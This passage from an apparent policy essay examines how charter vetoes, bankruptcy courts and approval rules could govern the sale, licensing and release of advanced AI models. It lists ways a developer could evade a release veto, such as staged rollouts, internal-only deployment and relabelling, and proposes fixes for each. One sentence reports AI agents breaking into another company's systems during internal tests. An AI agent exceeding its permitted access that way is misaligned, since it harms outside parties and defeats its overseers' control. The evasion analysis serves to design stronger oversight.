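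The judge looked at more than price. He let the opening bid from Smirks and Pangs go forward only if Character.AI named the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, which the company had tried to keep secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale because of children's chat records. The company now says that the buyer will not receive any accounts or data of users under 18. A hearing on both sales is due on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31.

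Bankruptcy gives outsiders a chance to be heard that Holzmüller does not. But the judge's main task is to get a good price for the creditors, and nobody has to test whether a model would be dangerous in the buyer's hands. That may matter little for companion chatbots, but the weights of a failed developer's model that could break into hospital networks would go through the same process in the same few weeks.

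A mission body's veto might not survive bankruptcy. In 2016 a Delaware bankruptcy court refused to enforce a creditor's veto over a company's bankruptcy filing, although the creditor held an ownership unit created to give it that veto. In 2018 a federal appeals court enforced such a veto for an investor that had put $15 million into the company. A trust whose only share has no claim on profits is neither a creditor nor an ordinary investor, so it is unclear whether a court would enforce its veto.

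Congress could close this gap more reliably than a charter can. Federal law already provides for an independent ombudsman to advise the judge when a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in breach of its privacy policy. A similar rule could require a safety report before a judge approves the sale of a highly capable model's weights.

### Which rules would have caught the deals

The table shows how different approval rules would have applied to the four licences if each rule had been in force at the seller. The broader list includes the trigger for buyers that hire more than a quarter of the seller's researchers.

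| Rule | Deals it would probably have covered | Moment at which it would have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Holzmüller as German courts apply it | None with any certainty | After the announcement, if a shareholder sued at once |
| Adapted open test | Inflection and Groq; Character.AI and Windsurf doubtful | Before signing if the board asked, otherwise in court |
| List that covers only exclusive licences | None | Never |
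| Broader list | Inflection and Groq; the other two depending on how many researchers left | Before signing, if the buyer's hiring plans were known |
| Mission body that elects most directors | Any deal that came before the board | At the board's vote |

Holzmüller fits these deals badly because none moved a business into a subsidiary, and each seller remained in business. The adapted test fits Groq's deal better, because a company that has lost nearly all its engineers cannot promptly undo the deal's effects and has probably departed from its purpose. Character.AI kept its app and most of its staff, so its board could have argued that it was still doing what it was founded to do.

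The hiring threshold in the broader list could miss important deals. In August 2024 Amazon made a $380 million licensing deal with the robotics company Covariant and hired its three founders and a quarter of its workforce, according to *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era*. If Amazon hired the same share of the researchers, a rule that requires *more* than a quarter would not have covered the deal, even though every founder left. The list should therefore also name the people who matter most. It could require consent for any licence to a buyer that hires two of ten named researchers within a year before or after signing.

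A written list also has to describe the transaction broadly. The charter of the display company Stream TV required a class of stockholders to approve any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all its assets or intellectual property. In 2020 the company, which was short of money, agreed to hand its assets to a new company for the benefit of its secured creditors. A lower court ruled that no vote was necessary because the company was failing. The Delaware Supreme Court (2022) reversed and enforced the charter. The decision shows that a list can be stronger than the statute, but it came about two years after the agreement. By then, a buyer of model weights could have trained and sold several successors.

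A mission body that elects directors does not need a definition of a licence, because its directors can vote against any deal that reaches them. But if the chief executive negotiates in secret and presents the deal on the day the staff are due to leave, the directors can only decide whether the company gets the fee or nothing. The company could require management to tell the mission body as soon as talks about a licence or a group hire begin. None of the four sellers is known to have had such a body.

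### Ways round a veto on releases

No developer is known to have evaded a release veto, partly because hardly any developers have one. But the gaps in such a veto are easy to see, and a company can close most of them when it writes the rule.

One gap is that a developer could release a model in stages to avoid or delay the need for consent. Suppose Elbmodell needs consent to offer a model to more than 10,000 customers. It could sign up 9,900 businesses with an average of 1,000 employees each, and almost ten million people would be able to use the model without consent. Or it could start with 50 customers and add more every week. By the time it reached the limit, refusing consent would mean taking the model away from thousands of businesses that relied on it.

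The rule should therefore apply from the first customer outside the company and count people with access rather than contracts. The approver could consent to a release plan in advance, for example 1,000 people in the first week and 100,000 in the second, provided that specified tests show no new danger. Outside safety testers would need an exemption, because otherwise the developer would have to seek approval before it knew what the model could do.

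A developer can also avoid a release veto by using the model only internally. It could give a new model to all 5,000 of its employees and let thousands of copies write software, run experiments and help train the next model. The company would gain much of the commercial benefit, and agents could still cause harm outside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests.

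To cover internal use, the rule could require consent before anyone beyond a small test team uses the model, or before the model acts on its own on any system connected to the internet. Consent for internal use should not count as consent for release, because customers will try things that employees would not. Requiring consent at this stage could delay safety researchers, who need to work with a new model early. The test team must therefore be large enough to include them and must not have to wait for a vote.

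If consent is necessary only for a "new model", a developer can still avoid seeking it by calling a much more capable system an update and leaving the old name on the website. A better rule would identify the approved model by a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file of weights. In practice, the code changes if anything in the file changes. Any other file would count as a new model unless an exemption applied.

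The exemption could allow small updates as long as their combined extra training stayed within a set limit. If the approved model took 10²⁶ computing operations to train, Elbmodell might be allowed to add up to 10²⁴, or 1%, across all updates since the last approval. Five updates of 0.2% each would reach that limit, so a sixth would need consent. An urgent repair that only made the model refuse more requests could go out at once, provided Elbmodell notified the approver the same day.

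A fingerprint does not detect every improvement, because a model can become more capable while its weights stay the same. For example, Elbmodell could let the model work on each problem for ten hours instead of ten minutes, or connect it to better hacking tools. So the company should test the product's capabilities in the form customers will receive, and repeat the tests whenever it adds a major tool or greatly increases the computing time per task.

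Somebody will eventually get round even a careful list. The company could add a clause that treats connected steps as one decision, so that a licence in March and a group hire in June count together. This would bring back some of the uncertainty of an open test. To limit that uncertainty, the rules could let management describe a plan it is unsure about to the approver and get a binding answer within five working days on whether the plan needs consent.
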